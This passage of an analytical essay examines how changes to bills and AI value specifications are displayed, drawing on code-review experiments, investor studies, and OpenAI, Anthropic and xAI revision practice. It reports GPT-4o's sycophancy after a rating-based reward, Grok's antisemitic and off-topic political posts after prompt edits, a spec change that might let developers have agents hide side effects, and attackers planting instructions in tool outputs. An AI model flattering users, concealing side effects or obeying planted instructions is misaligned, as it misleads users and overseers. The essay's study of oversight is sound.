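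Members can be unaware of a change whether it turns out well or badly, but people investigate only when it turns out badly. Berman gave the subcommittee an example that caused no trouble. Recording artists and other celebrities had complained that strangers were registering their names as web addresses, so he and Coble added a remedy to a bill through a House floor amendment. Berman said he would be amazed "if there were five Members of Congress who knew what was happening". The artists were pleased, and nobody called it a failure of process. Similarly, Feinstein told the Senate that the 1986 law giving the Attorney General a share in interim appointments had itself passed in a bill described as technical corrections. The House committee's account traces that change to a request from the Attorney General and mentions no scandal.

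Successful reviews are even harder to see. In the Senate on November 20, Grassley described "scrubbing" other committees' bills for tax provisions as routine. The week before, his committee had defeated a spending provision that would have cut off money for agencies helping the IRS learn about Americans' foreign investments. That catch is on record only because Grassley used it as an example in a speech about a different catch. Usually an aide notices a problem, calls the drafter and gets the sentence changed, and the published bill shows no sign of the conversation. If comparative prints produce many such catches, the evidence is mostly in people's memories and old email.

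The floor objections of the 1960s are slight evidence that some legislators read prints closely. Robert Griffin found a single wrong word, and Paul Findley found a single unmarked date. But both were objecting to the print, not reporting something harmful it had revealed in a bill, and they may have read so closely because they were looking for grounds to object.

A marked text might also deter harmful edits. A drafter who knows that opponents will see "120 days" struck out may decide not to propose the change, or may first ask the affected senators. This makes it hard to judge rules that require marked text by the share of bad edits that reviewers catch, because that share leaves out the edits that drafters decided not to propose.

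| | Before displays | After displays |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful edits that drafters propose | 100 | 50 |
| Edits that reviewers catch | 60 | 25 |
| Harmful edits enacted | 40 | 25 |
| Share of proposed edits caught | 60% | 50% |

Reviewers caught a smaller share of harmful edits, but only because drafters stopped proposing the ones that were easiest to spot. The number of harmful edits that became law fell by more than a third, so the rule was working, though someone who looked only at the catch rate would recommend abolishing it.

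Drafters could also respond by moving harmful edits into free-standing provisions or conference texts. The prints would then contain fewer harmful edits, but the law would be no better. Grassley and Baucus's allegation is the closest thing to evidence of this in the three cases, but it concerns avoiding a rival committee rather than a print.

All three provisions entered in conference. Comparative prints may deter or expose bad edits at the committee stage, so that the surviving ones turn up later. But conferences also produce long bills under deadline pressure, often with few people in the room, and would probably produce bad edits whatever the rules on committee reports. Three cases chosen for their notoriety cannot show which explanation is right, or how many harmless or beneficial provisions entered the same way. The latter is only partly known even for the 2004 spending bill. In its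 letter, the Finance Committee listed several more provisions that it considered intrusions on its territory, including one that reversed a recent Supreme Court decision on certain retirement benefits, and none of them caused a similar uproar.

Committees could collect better evidence without running an experiment. The Finance Committee already searches other committees' bills for tax provisions, so its staff could record each problem they find, how they found it (through a comparative print, a word search or ordinary reading), and whether the drafter agreed to change it. This log would omit edits that everyone missed and edits that drafters decided not to attempt, but it would show whether prints help readers find problems they do not find in other ways.

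## What experiments show about readers of marked changes

Nobody seems to have tested comparative prints on legislative staff, but researchers have run similar experiments on software developers, who read marked changes almost every day. When a developer wants to change a program, a colleague usually reviews the change first. The developer submits proposed edits to one or more files as a pull request, and a review tool shows the old and new text with the differences marked. Researchers can plant a defect in a practice change and count how many reviewers report it.

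Such experiments measure how often people miss a problem in a marked text, but not how much the marks helped, because every participant gets the same kind of display.

### Position and length

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review a change covering five short files. The researchers had planted one defect in each of two files. In one, the documentation promised 10% off to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave the discount only to those above level 2. The other was missing a command, so the program overcharged British customers for shipping. About half the participants saw the discount error in the first file and the shipping error in the last, and the rest saw them in the opposite order.

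| Planted defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping error | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount error was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues describe it as 64% lower odds of detection, where odds are the number of reviewers who found the defect divided by the number who missed it. The share of reviewers who found it fell by about 40%, a smaller drop than the odds figure may suggest.

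The detection rates matter as much as the difference between them. Thirty of the 106 participants found neither defect, although they had fewer than 300 lines of code to review. A small amendment to a statute that replaced "two or more" with "more than two" would exclude people in the same way as the discount error. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet nearly three quarters said that a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects. Everyday reviewers might do worse, because the researchers left out people who wrote no comments and spent under ten minutes. But developers who review their own team's code have more reason to be careful than volunteers do.

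Real reviews show the same pattern. Fregnan and colleagues found that in 219,476 pull requests from popular open-source projects, later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the size of the changes and whether the file was a test.

File order seems to have a much smaller effect on actual bugs. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests. Among files that developers changed again in the next pull request, the new change fixed a bug in 56.7% of those that had been listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. This difference is very small by the standard measure of effect size (d = 0.044), and order may not explain all of it, because only a very large pull request has a thirtieth file and alphabetical order tends to group files of the same kind.

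Rahman and colleagues found a clearer pattern for length. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that a given file would receive any comment. If that rate held, a file with a 50% chance of a comment in a five-file change would have about a 29% chance in a fifteen-file change. However, comments are an imperfect sign of careful reading, and files that later needed bug fixes had received slightly more comments than other files.

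Smaller changes were not always safer. Bug rates were above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, about 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Alternatively, developers may make many small changes to code that was already troublesome.

It is also unclear how much a better order would help. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) describes two earlier experiments. In one, reviewers who read the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests and just as many in the main code, but fewer problems that would make the main code hard to maintain. The other found no substantial evidence that order affected performance, but it did find that people with greater working memory were better at finding defects that depend on code in several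 places. The bottled-water definition in the wells example is a problem of this type, since a reader has to remember it while reading a different section.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

A simple instruction can have a much larger effect than position. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 participants a 160-line change with two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group got no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security, and two of those also had to work through a checklist.

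| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction raised detection by about 40 percentage points for both flaws. The paper's summary says the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is again a ratio of odds. Many uninstructed reviewers who missed the logged password said they had been focusing on other things, such as the code's structure.

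Most of the gain came from a single sentence about what mattered. The checklists made no significant difference, even though the shorter one contained only questions relevant to the change. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the checklists, but it gives little evidence that reviewers need a detailed form.

A prompt helps less when the problem is unfamiliar. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers each reviewed a change that accepted a user's input without checking it. In one version, the flaw allowed SQL injection, a famous attack in which a user types database commands into a form, and 52 of 80 reviewers found it. In the other, the unchecked input was a quantity, a flaw with no famous attack associated with it, and only 14 of 66 found it. The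 researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and invited them to look again. On this second look, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection flaw, but only 7 of 52 found the unchecked quantity.

The same change contained an ordinary bug, which about half the participants found in their first review but nobody reported in the second. The warning about security gave reviewers little reason to search for it, and some may have been tired or stopped once they found the security flaw. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer with a narrow assignment may overlook other problems. The 2022 experiment can't settle this because the researchers had tried to remove every defect except the two security flaws.

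The main experiment by Spadini and colleagues is more reassuring. They asked 85 developers to review code, and showed some of them a comment that another reviewer had supposedly left about one bug. For three of the four bugs tested, the comment made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to help people find another bug of the same type and distract them from other types. The exception was a missing check for an absent value, which reviewers don't normally think about. People who saw a comment about that bug were much more likely to find a second instance of it, and were no worse at finding other bugs. This fits the security results, since in both cases the prompt reminded reviewers of something they would otherwise have ignored.

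### Investors who could have compared the texts

Code reviewers are shown where the text has changed, but investors usually get a company's annual report as clean text and have to compare it with last year's themselves. This is easy because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes both reports and an ordinary word processor can mark the differences. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) investigated in *Lazy Prices* whether share prices behave as if investors make the comparison.

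They collected the annual and quarterly reports of US public companies from 1995 to 2014 and compared each report with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier. The average annual report was about 44,000 words long. They measured similarity in four ways:

- Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both reports, divided by the number that appear in either. If a company adds "worldwide" to "We expect demand to increase", the result is 5/6, or 0.83.
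- Cosine similarity also takes account of how often each word appears. For the same example it is 0.91.
- Minimum edit distance is the smallest number of edits that would turn one text into the other.
- The last measure counts the words that a comparison program marks as changed and adjusts for the length of the reports.

All four measure how much a text changed regardless of how important the change was, so they would barely register an edit like the one in the wells bill. *Lazy Prices* is therefore mainly evidence about extensively revised reports.

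Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They then calculated the return on a portfolio that bought shares in the group with the least change and bet against the group with the most. Weighted by company size, the portfolio earned 34 to 58 basis points a month (0.34% to 0.58%), and standard risk factors did not explain the gain. The larger figure in the paper's abstract, 188 basis points, applies only to changes in the section where companies describe their risks.

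The timing of the returns is the main evidence about whether investors noticed the changes. If investors had noticed and understood them, prices should have moved when the reports came out. Cohen and colleagues found no detectable movement in the ten days before or after publication. Prices drifted over the following months as news arrived, and did not later reverse. A reversal would have suggested that investors had overreacted to the news. Since there was none, the most likely explanation is that the reports contained real information that most investors missed.

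One of the paper's examples is Baxter International, a medical products company. In its 2008 report, Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. In its 2009 report, published in February 2010, it called the possible charges "substantial" and added "including significant asset impairments". It also mentioned recalls and the Food and Drug Administration much more often. The share price hardly moved for two months. Then the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening the rules on infusion pumps, and soon afterwards that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks. A redline would have shown investors the new words in February, but they would still have had to judge whether the words reflected a real problem or only a lawyer's caution.

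Cohen and colleagues also used the SEC's download records to look for investors who compared reports. When more of a company's readers downloaded both the current report and the previous year's, its share price reacted more when the report came out and drifted less afterwards. The drift was about 22% smaller for a typical (one standard deviation) increase in such downloads, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four similarity measures.

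About a third of the reports contained explicit comparisons, such as "compared to last year", and the drift was concentrated in the other two thirds. This may be the closest thing to evidence that pointing out a change helps readers, but it is indirect. The phrases usually compare a company's results, not the wording of its reports, and companies that volunteer comparisons may differ from the rest in other ways. Share prices also can't show how many people noticed a change without understanding it.

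### Marked text against clean text

No published study seems to have compared readers of a marked contract or policy with readers of clean copies of the old and new versions.

*Contract Negotiation and Review Chaos* (2025), an article by a practitioner, describes some lawyers who work from a redline and others who edit the document they receive, trusting that the other side left Track Changes on. If someone turned it off for one edit, the document could mislead readers in the same way as the 1968 farm bill's print, which left one date unmarked. According to the article, comparison programs also often mark changes that nobody made.

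Marks might also draw attention away from the unmarked words around them. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with legal experts about a tool that prints less important words in gray. Several said it resembled their own highlighting and would help them navigate a document. But some worried about losing context and missing small words, such as "at least", or the difference between "must" and "may". A redline doesn't gray out unchanged text, though a hurried reader may still treat that text as background. In section 4 of the Public Wells Act, the reader needs the unmarked word "unless" to understand what the change from "and" to "or" does.

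### AI reviews and AI summaries

An AI model can read the marked text first and flag what seems important for the reviewer. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested a similar arrangement in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, in which 29 developers completed 72 reviews of short programs with planted problems. The developers read whole programs, not marked changes. They did a third of the reviews alone, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that identified every planted problem, which the researchers had prepared but presented as automatic.

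Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues, but most of the extra ones were minor. They found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers working alone. ChatGPT's reviews had already identified 42% on average. If the developers had kept those and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. This estimate is rough because the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder, but the developers added surprisingly little of their own.

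Developers who started from ChatGPT's review still read the code, and they spent about as long on the task as developers working alone, partly because they had to check ChatGPT's comments. But they concentrated on the places ChatGPT had pointed out. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers working alone.

Current models are far better at finding defects than GPT-4 was, so the results for the complete review may be a better guide to the present. Developers who started from that review usually reported all the planted problems, which suggests that a strong AI reviewer could raise detection a great deal. But the developers took no less time, and their comments clustered around the ones they had been given. If a very good review omitted an important problem, its readers might be unlikely to find it. The experiment didn't test this, or whether developers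 would have rejected a false comment.

People and models can also notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with 447 suggestions that human reviewers had made about the same changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of those suggestions, but about 40% of the many other issues it raised were meaningful. A team would want both sets of comments, and Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. Developers may not like this order. In a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred to see the AI's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial did not measure which problems they caught.

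Most evidence on AI summaries comes from other kinds of reading. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier findings that people who see an AI summary of search results are less likely to click through to the sources. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), a summary changed people's opinions even though everything in it also appeared in the search results below. Readers spent about the same time on the page with or without the summary. The researchers took this to mean that both groups paid similar attention, but the page with a summary had more text, so its readers may have spent less time on the results.

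Reading with AI help doesn't always reduce understanding. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), people who let AI do more of the note-taking finished faster and scored no lower on comprehension than those who did more of the work themselves. But a reader can understand a document's main points without noticing that one condition has changed. None of these studies tested summaries of amendments, so it is still unknown whether such summaries lead reviewers to skip the marked text.

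A summary may also be wrong because the model never received the marks. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) examines how software can lose formatting when it passes Word documents to an AI model. If a program dropped the strikethrough from the wells amendment, the model would read that a second test has confirmed the contamination "and or" the residents have another source of water. If the drafter had used Track Changes, a program might instead omit the deleted "and", as the researchers' own earlier scans did with tracked deletions. The model would then read a clear sentence with no sign that anything had changed.

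Giving the model two clean versions avoids that problem, but the model then has to find the differences itself. *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of AI systems that answer questions about changing documents, reports that legal texts are harder for these systems than software manuals. Successive versions of a statute are nearly identical and come without a list of changes. An ordinary comparison program can find the differences reliably, so a model probably works best from the program's output, with deletions and insertions labeled in words.

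### What carries over to statutes and value specifications

A code reviewer can often check code against documentation of what it should do, as with the discount. A legislator has no such standard for the wells bill, since its sponsor may want either condition alone to be enough. Readers of law have to notice an edit, work out its effect and decide whether they want it. The detection rates from code review therefore can't serve as estimates for committee staff or for people who review a value specification, though the direction of the effects is a better guide than their size.

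Length probably matters in all these settings. Code reviewers commented less on each file as the number of files grew, and investors missed extensive changes in very long reports. But cutting context to shorten a display has drawbacks too, as John Bell Williams argued in 1966 when a committee's print left out two subsections. The high bug rates for the smallest pull requests are consistent with that concern.

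The evidence on order is weaker. Order had a large effect for one planted defect and no clear effect for another, and the difference in project records was tiny. A redline normally follows the order of the document, so an important edit can easily come last. Asking two reviewers to start at different points would take almost no extra effort and make them less likely to lose concentration at the same passage.

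The nearest experiment on labels is *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), which tracked reviewers' eyes as they read human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. The label made reviewers spend more time on the code but didn't change how they scrutinized it. An AI label might make a reader suspicious, whereas "technical", the heading over the 1999 copyright amendment, suggests that a change needs little scrutiny. Such a heading probably reduces attention, because reviewers in the security experiments missed flaws when they were thinking about something else. Researchers could test this directly by labeling the same edit "technical" for one group and "substantive" for another.

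Prompts have the strongest support. The Senate Finance Committee's staff were in effect following one when they searched other committees' bills for tax provisions and found the section on tax returns. Developers of a value specification might similarly ask one reviewer to look only for changes in who can override a rule. That reviewer would have a good chance of noticing if truthfulness moved from the "user" level to "guideline", but might miss a new exception elsewhere, so somebody else would need to look for other kinds of change. Someone also has to think of a danger before they can write a prompt for it. Developers could use seeded edits to learn which kinds of change their reviewers tend to miss, and write prompts for those.

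## How AI value specifications are changed and shown today

OpenAI and Anthropic revise their value specifications by publishing the whole document again, so anyone with both versions can make a redline with an ordinary comparison program. A bill instead contains instructions for amending the law, so the House's software must first interpret each instruction, find the current law and carry out the edit.

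Such a redline also shows some changes that a comparative print would leave out. If the Public Wells Act were a value specification, the temporary power to close wells without notice would have to appear in the new version, and the program would mark it as an insertion. The program would not mark the notice requirement, so a reader would still have to notice that the new passage suspends it.

The disadvantage of reissuing a text is that any sentence may have changed, and a reader who gets only a new 100-page specification isn't told which ones did. An amending bill at least names the sections it edits.

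### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates. Most changes respond to public feedback, problems that staff find in development and testing, new company policies, or new capabilities and products. OpenAI usually tries to describe the behavior it wants from its models up to three months ahead.

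OpenAI involves many people because nobody can keep all the behaviors, the training process and the consequences in mind at once. That is a good reason, and reviewers from different fields probably notice different problems. But if each reviewer concentrates on the passages in their own field, a change in who can override a rule may get little attention. OpenAI's account does not specify whether every approver reads a redline of the whole document.

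The public record is good by the standards of this field. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the company was giving up its copyright in the Model Spec and creating a public repository for it on GitHub, a website where programmers store and compare versions of files. It also said OpenAI would stop writing a blog post for every update. The repository holds the source text and, according to OpenAI, an archive of every released version from the second one onward. A reader can therefore find the right base text far more easily than someone looking for the current wording of a federal statute.

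The repository seems to reveal less about individual edits. Programmers normally save each change separately, as a "commit" with a short note on its purpose. Around October 2025 the repository's front page showed only three commits, which suggests OpenAI uploads each release as a single batch. An outsider can see that a sentence changed between two releases, but probably not who proposed the change or what else OpenAI considered.

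Dated versions also don't show which text a particular model was trained on. Someone moving from a model trained on the December 2025 text to one trained on the October 2026 text would need a redline covering both updates in between, but OpenAI's most recent redline or changelog entry would cover only one.

OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". But readers can miss an explicit edit in a reissued document.

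### Release notes and the August 2026 update

Most people who follow the Model Spec probably learn about revisions from short release notes. The first four notes in this table come from OpenAI's help pages. The fifth comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies such notices.

| Update | Main changes in the note | How OpenAI described other changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | New order of authority; principles for models that take actions | Five more highlights from the changelog |
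| October 27, 2025 | Mental health; users' real-world relationships; authority of tool outputs | "minor copy edits and clarifications" |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | "minor edits and clarifications" |
| August 18, 2026 | Teenagers' relationships with the model; false premises; outdated guidance removed; new section on capabilities and limits | "a few other small changes and copy edits" |
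| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values; context, memory and oversight; most style guidance retired | "adjusts some behavioral defaults" |

A good explanatory note can be more useful than a redline. Until September 2025, the Model Spec gave its Platform and System levels equal authority. OpenAI then renamed Platform "Root" and placed it above System. The note explained that System had lost its equal rank. A redline would mostly have shown one name replacing another, and a reader could easily have thought that only the labels had changed.

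Even specialists can miss such an announcement. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, still put Platform at the top of the order and left out System. The institute's researchers may have worked from an earlier version.

The word "clarified" in OpenAI's October 2025 note could mislead readers. Under the change it describes, a model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having "implicit authority" if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A tool output is whatever comes back to the model from a web search or another program, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. The edit may only have recorded existing practice, but it concerns whose instructions a model should follow, and a reader who skipped clarifications would have missed it. The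 1999 copyright amendment had a similar problem with the word "technical".

In its August 2026 note, published exactly eight months after the previous one, OpenAI lists four changes and then mentions other small changes and copy edits. It doesn't say how many other changes there are or which sections they are in, and "small" could refer to their length or their effect. In the two previous notes, OpenAI said the remaining edits were for consistency and readability. Mentioning small changes alongside copy edits may mean that some of them affected substance, or may just be casual wording. Readers can find out only by comparing the August text with the December text.

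Some of the four named changes would be easier to judge from such a comparison than others. The new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", would appear as one block of inserted text. A reader could understand it without the old version, though it might overlap with existing rules on honesty.

Readers would need to see the deleted guidance to judge whether "outdated" was a fair description, though it may well have been. In March, OpenAI had cited as an example a passage that told earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculations, which newer models learn to do without being told. If the August deletions were similar, they probably made little difference to how current models behave.

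The two clarifications, on teenagers and on false premises, are the ones where a reader would most need the old and new wording together. Suppose that the passage on false premises had changed like this (the wording is invented):

> If a question rests on a false premise, the assistant should ~~correct the premise before answering~~ *answer without endorsing the premise*.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil well water to remove the lead. Boiling doesn't remove lead, and under the old wording a model should say so first. Under the new wording, it could reply only that boiling for a minute kills most germs. That is true and doesn't endorse the person's mistaken belief, but the person might keep drinking water with lead in it. An editor could still, in good faith, call this edit a clarification.

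### A redline of the October 2026 rewrite

The October revision is easier to assess because Mowshowitz published a commentary based on a marked comparison. It covers what seemed new and important to Mowshowitz rather than every edit, so its findings depend on one reader's judgment. Readers can compare some of them with OpenAI's release note.

| Finding | Treatment in the release note |
|---|---|
| The rule on side effects moved from root level to user level | "revises guidance on controlling and communicating side effects" |
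| Material on kindness, loving humanity and being curious was cut | "retires most detailed style guidance" |
| The account of what root-level rules are for had a new emphasis | Not mentioned |
| A different list of sources of risk replaced the old one | Not mentioned |
| The red-line principles, OpenAI's most basic commitments, stayed the same | Not mentioned |

The note was only two paragraphs long, and OpenAI also published a longer announcement and a changelog. The changelog was more specific about side effects. Mowshowitz quotes its entry: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." The entry has the same weakness as an amendatory instruction, because it gives the new level without the old one. A reader can't tell from the entry alone whether the rule gained or lost authority.

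According to Mowshowitz, the principle lost authority, since users can explicitly override a user-level principle but not a root-level one. Mowshowitz disliked the change but reported an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference given what users could already do. That may be right for users, but the change could matter for developers, whose instructions rank above the user level. A company that built an agent on GPT might now be able to tell the agent not to report some side effects, unless another rule prevented that.

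A second edit seems to strengthen the protection against side effects that the first seems to weaken. Under a root-level rule in the new version, GPT must assume that its side effects are real, even if the task appears to be a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. A redline would mark both edits, but they could be many pages apart, so a reader might see only one and misjudge the overall change.

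Mowshowitz's strongest objection was to the label "style guidance". The passages on loving humanity and being curious had been user-level sections, like the one on truthfulness, which made them stronger than guidelines like those on tone. OpenAI could answer that it had long put the model's default personality under the heading "Use appropriate style", so the label described where the passages were. Both points seem fair. A reader could have learned from the label which part of the document had shrunk, but a reader who cared about those passages would have had little reason to look there.

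OpenAI's list of risks shows how a redline can mark every changed line without explaining the change. The old list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one has manipulation by third parties, failures originating with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. OpenAI seems to have merged the first two old categories and split the third. Mowshowitz would have kept misaligned goals and execution errors separate, since pursuing the wrong aim differs from making a mistake. A table tracing old provisions to new ones, like those for codification bills, would make the merger easier to see.

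The rewrite also moved the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, into a new section on faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A simple comparison program would probably distract readers by marking the move as a change, although Mowshowitz found the chain fundamentally unchanged.

OpenAI also began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" throughout the document. In an invented sentence, a redline might show:

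> ~~The assistant~~ *GPT* should warn the user ~~before~~ *after* it deletes a file.

Only the second change matters here, but if the new name appears in hundreds of sentences, a reader will soon stop looking closely at them. To prevent this, someone can replace "the assistant" with "GPT" in a copy of the old version before comparing the texts. The program will then mark only "before" and "after". The display should include a note that its base text has been adjusted, because that text no longer matches any version that OpenAI released.

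Mowshowitz had studied an earlier version of the document in depth, as few readers have, and could use the marked text to concentrate on what was new. Mowshowitz published a detailed commentary five days after the release, concluding that the new document was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI had already adopted the revision, so the commentary could influence only the next revision.

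### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, published in 2023, was a list of short principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for people with disabilities and announced it in the documentation for Claude 3. Anyone could understand that change from a one-sentence description.

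The January 2026 constitution, unlike the 2023 list, is a long explanation of Claude's intended character and the reasons for it. Anthropic seems not to have published a redline between the two, and one would have been nearly useless because it would have shown every old principle struck out and the whole new text inserted. To find out what happened to a particular principle, a reader would have to search the new document for the same idea in other words. Sometimes there might be no clear answer, since an explanation of good judgment can replace several rules without restating any of them. Later revisions of the 2026 text should be much easier to compare if Anthropic edits it instead of starting again.

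Askell and colleagues list "several Claude models" among the authors, an unusual and candid acknowledgment of the models' part in the work. But the credit covers the whole document, so a reader can't tell which sentences came from a model, or whether the models drafted entire passages or mainly commented on people's drafts. A passage on how Claude should respond to being corrected or shut down, for example, deserves a closer look if a Claude model proposed its wording, because the model's successors will train on it.

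Models now read these documents too. Mowshowitz, for example, used Claude Opus, a model from one company, to assess an edit to another company's specification. If a model assessed an edit that a related model had drafted, the two might miss the same problems, so its approval would be weaker evidence.

### Guidance outside the published documents

Even a perfect redline of a specification doesn't show changes to guidance kept elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec doesn't include every internal policy distinction, and says that much of the work of writing it is translating existing policies into something simpler. An internal policy could therefore change while its summary in the Model Spec remained accurate, and a redline would show no change. When OpenAI removes a passage, a redline also can't show whether the company has abandoned the guidance or moved it to an internal document.

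The two companies also differ in whether their published document prevails over other guidance. Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines on some subjects, but states that the constitution has "final authority" if they conflict. OpenAI's usage policies override the Model Spec in a conflict, according to the Future of Life Institute. A new usage policy could therefore work like a free-standing provision in a bill, changing how a passage applies without editing it. Anthropic's rule in principle lets readers rely more on the published text, since a change to a lesser guideline should never override it. But outsiders who can't see a guideline can't check whether it conflicts with the constitution or which of the two had more influence in training.

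Parts of a specification also differ in status. In the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the main body consists of instructions to the model, with commentary in separate blocks. If an editor moved a sentence from the instructions into a commentary block without changing its wording, it would stop being a direct instruction. A comparison could miss this change unless it covered formatting as well as words. Drafters of US bills face a similar issue with words inside and outside quotation marks.

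System prompts, another form of guidance, are text that a developer supplies to a model along with each conversation. Changing a system prompt can affect answers immediately, without any training. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a system prompt update meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The release note describes the intended effect but does not quote the old or new wording.

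In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no detailed published specification for Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama. Without one, outsiders have to infer from the model's behavior whether the developer has changed its aims. This situation may have improved since then. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, although little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

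### xAI's system prompts in 2025

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, started publishing its system prompts after an edit that it had not approved. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political subject. The prompt was not public at the time, so users discovered the edit through Grok's strange replies. xAI promised to publish the prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

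Within two months of the new arrangement, in early July, xAI added a line to the public prompt saying that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI removed the line that day. The public history recorded both the addition and the removal.

Publication helped people investigate. In May they had to rely on xAI's description of the edit, but in July they could read a suspicious line for themselves and see its date. This did not prevent the harm, because the line was already in use by the time outsiders could read it, and xAI's own review had either approved it or failed to stop it.

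The public line may not have been the main cause either. A few days later, xAI blamed a separate update to the software around the model. The update was active for 16 hours and, according to xAI, brought back old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. If that account is right, people who studied the public redline were looking at the wrong edit. But xAI had an interest in presenting the episode as a software fault, and both sets of instructions may have contributed. Outsiders could have judged this better if the public history had covered all the instructions Grok received.

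Regulators may get a fuller view than the public does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to describe a model's intended behavior in their reports to the EU's AI Office. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the description must include the model's principles, how it should prioritize those principles and its instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. These requirements do not include a comparison with the previous version. It is also unclear which system prompt a company must provide if it uses several with the same model, as xAI could with Grok on X and in a separate app.

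## Showing changes in behaviour as well as text

The number of marks in a redline is a poor guide to how much a model's answers will change. Moving truthfulness from the "user" level to "guideline" would add one mark to a redline of the Model Spec but could affect any conversation in which someone asked for facts. Renaming "the assistant" as "GPT" left marks throughout the document and probably changed few or no answers.

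When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the model's behaviour or the text. If it changes the text to match the model, a redline could show a page of edits even though the model's answers stay the same.

### A change in behaviour with no edit

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had started flattering them and praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic, and OpenAI did not edit it for the update, so a redline made that week would have shown no changes.

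OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had compared the old and new models before the release. The results of its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was probably worse than no evidence about sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model does well on that measure. A comparison of behaviour that measures the wrong thing can miss a change as easily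 as a redline can.

### Listing every decision that changes

For some kinds of rules, a computer can list every effect of an edit. One example is an access-control policy, a set of formal rules for who may read or change which records in a computer system. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a program that performs change-impact analysis by finding every request that would get different decisions under two versions of a policy.

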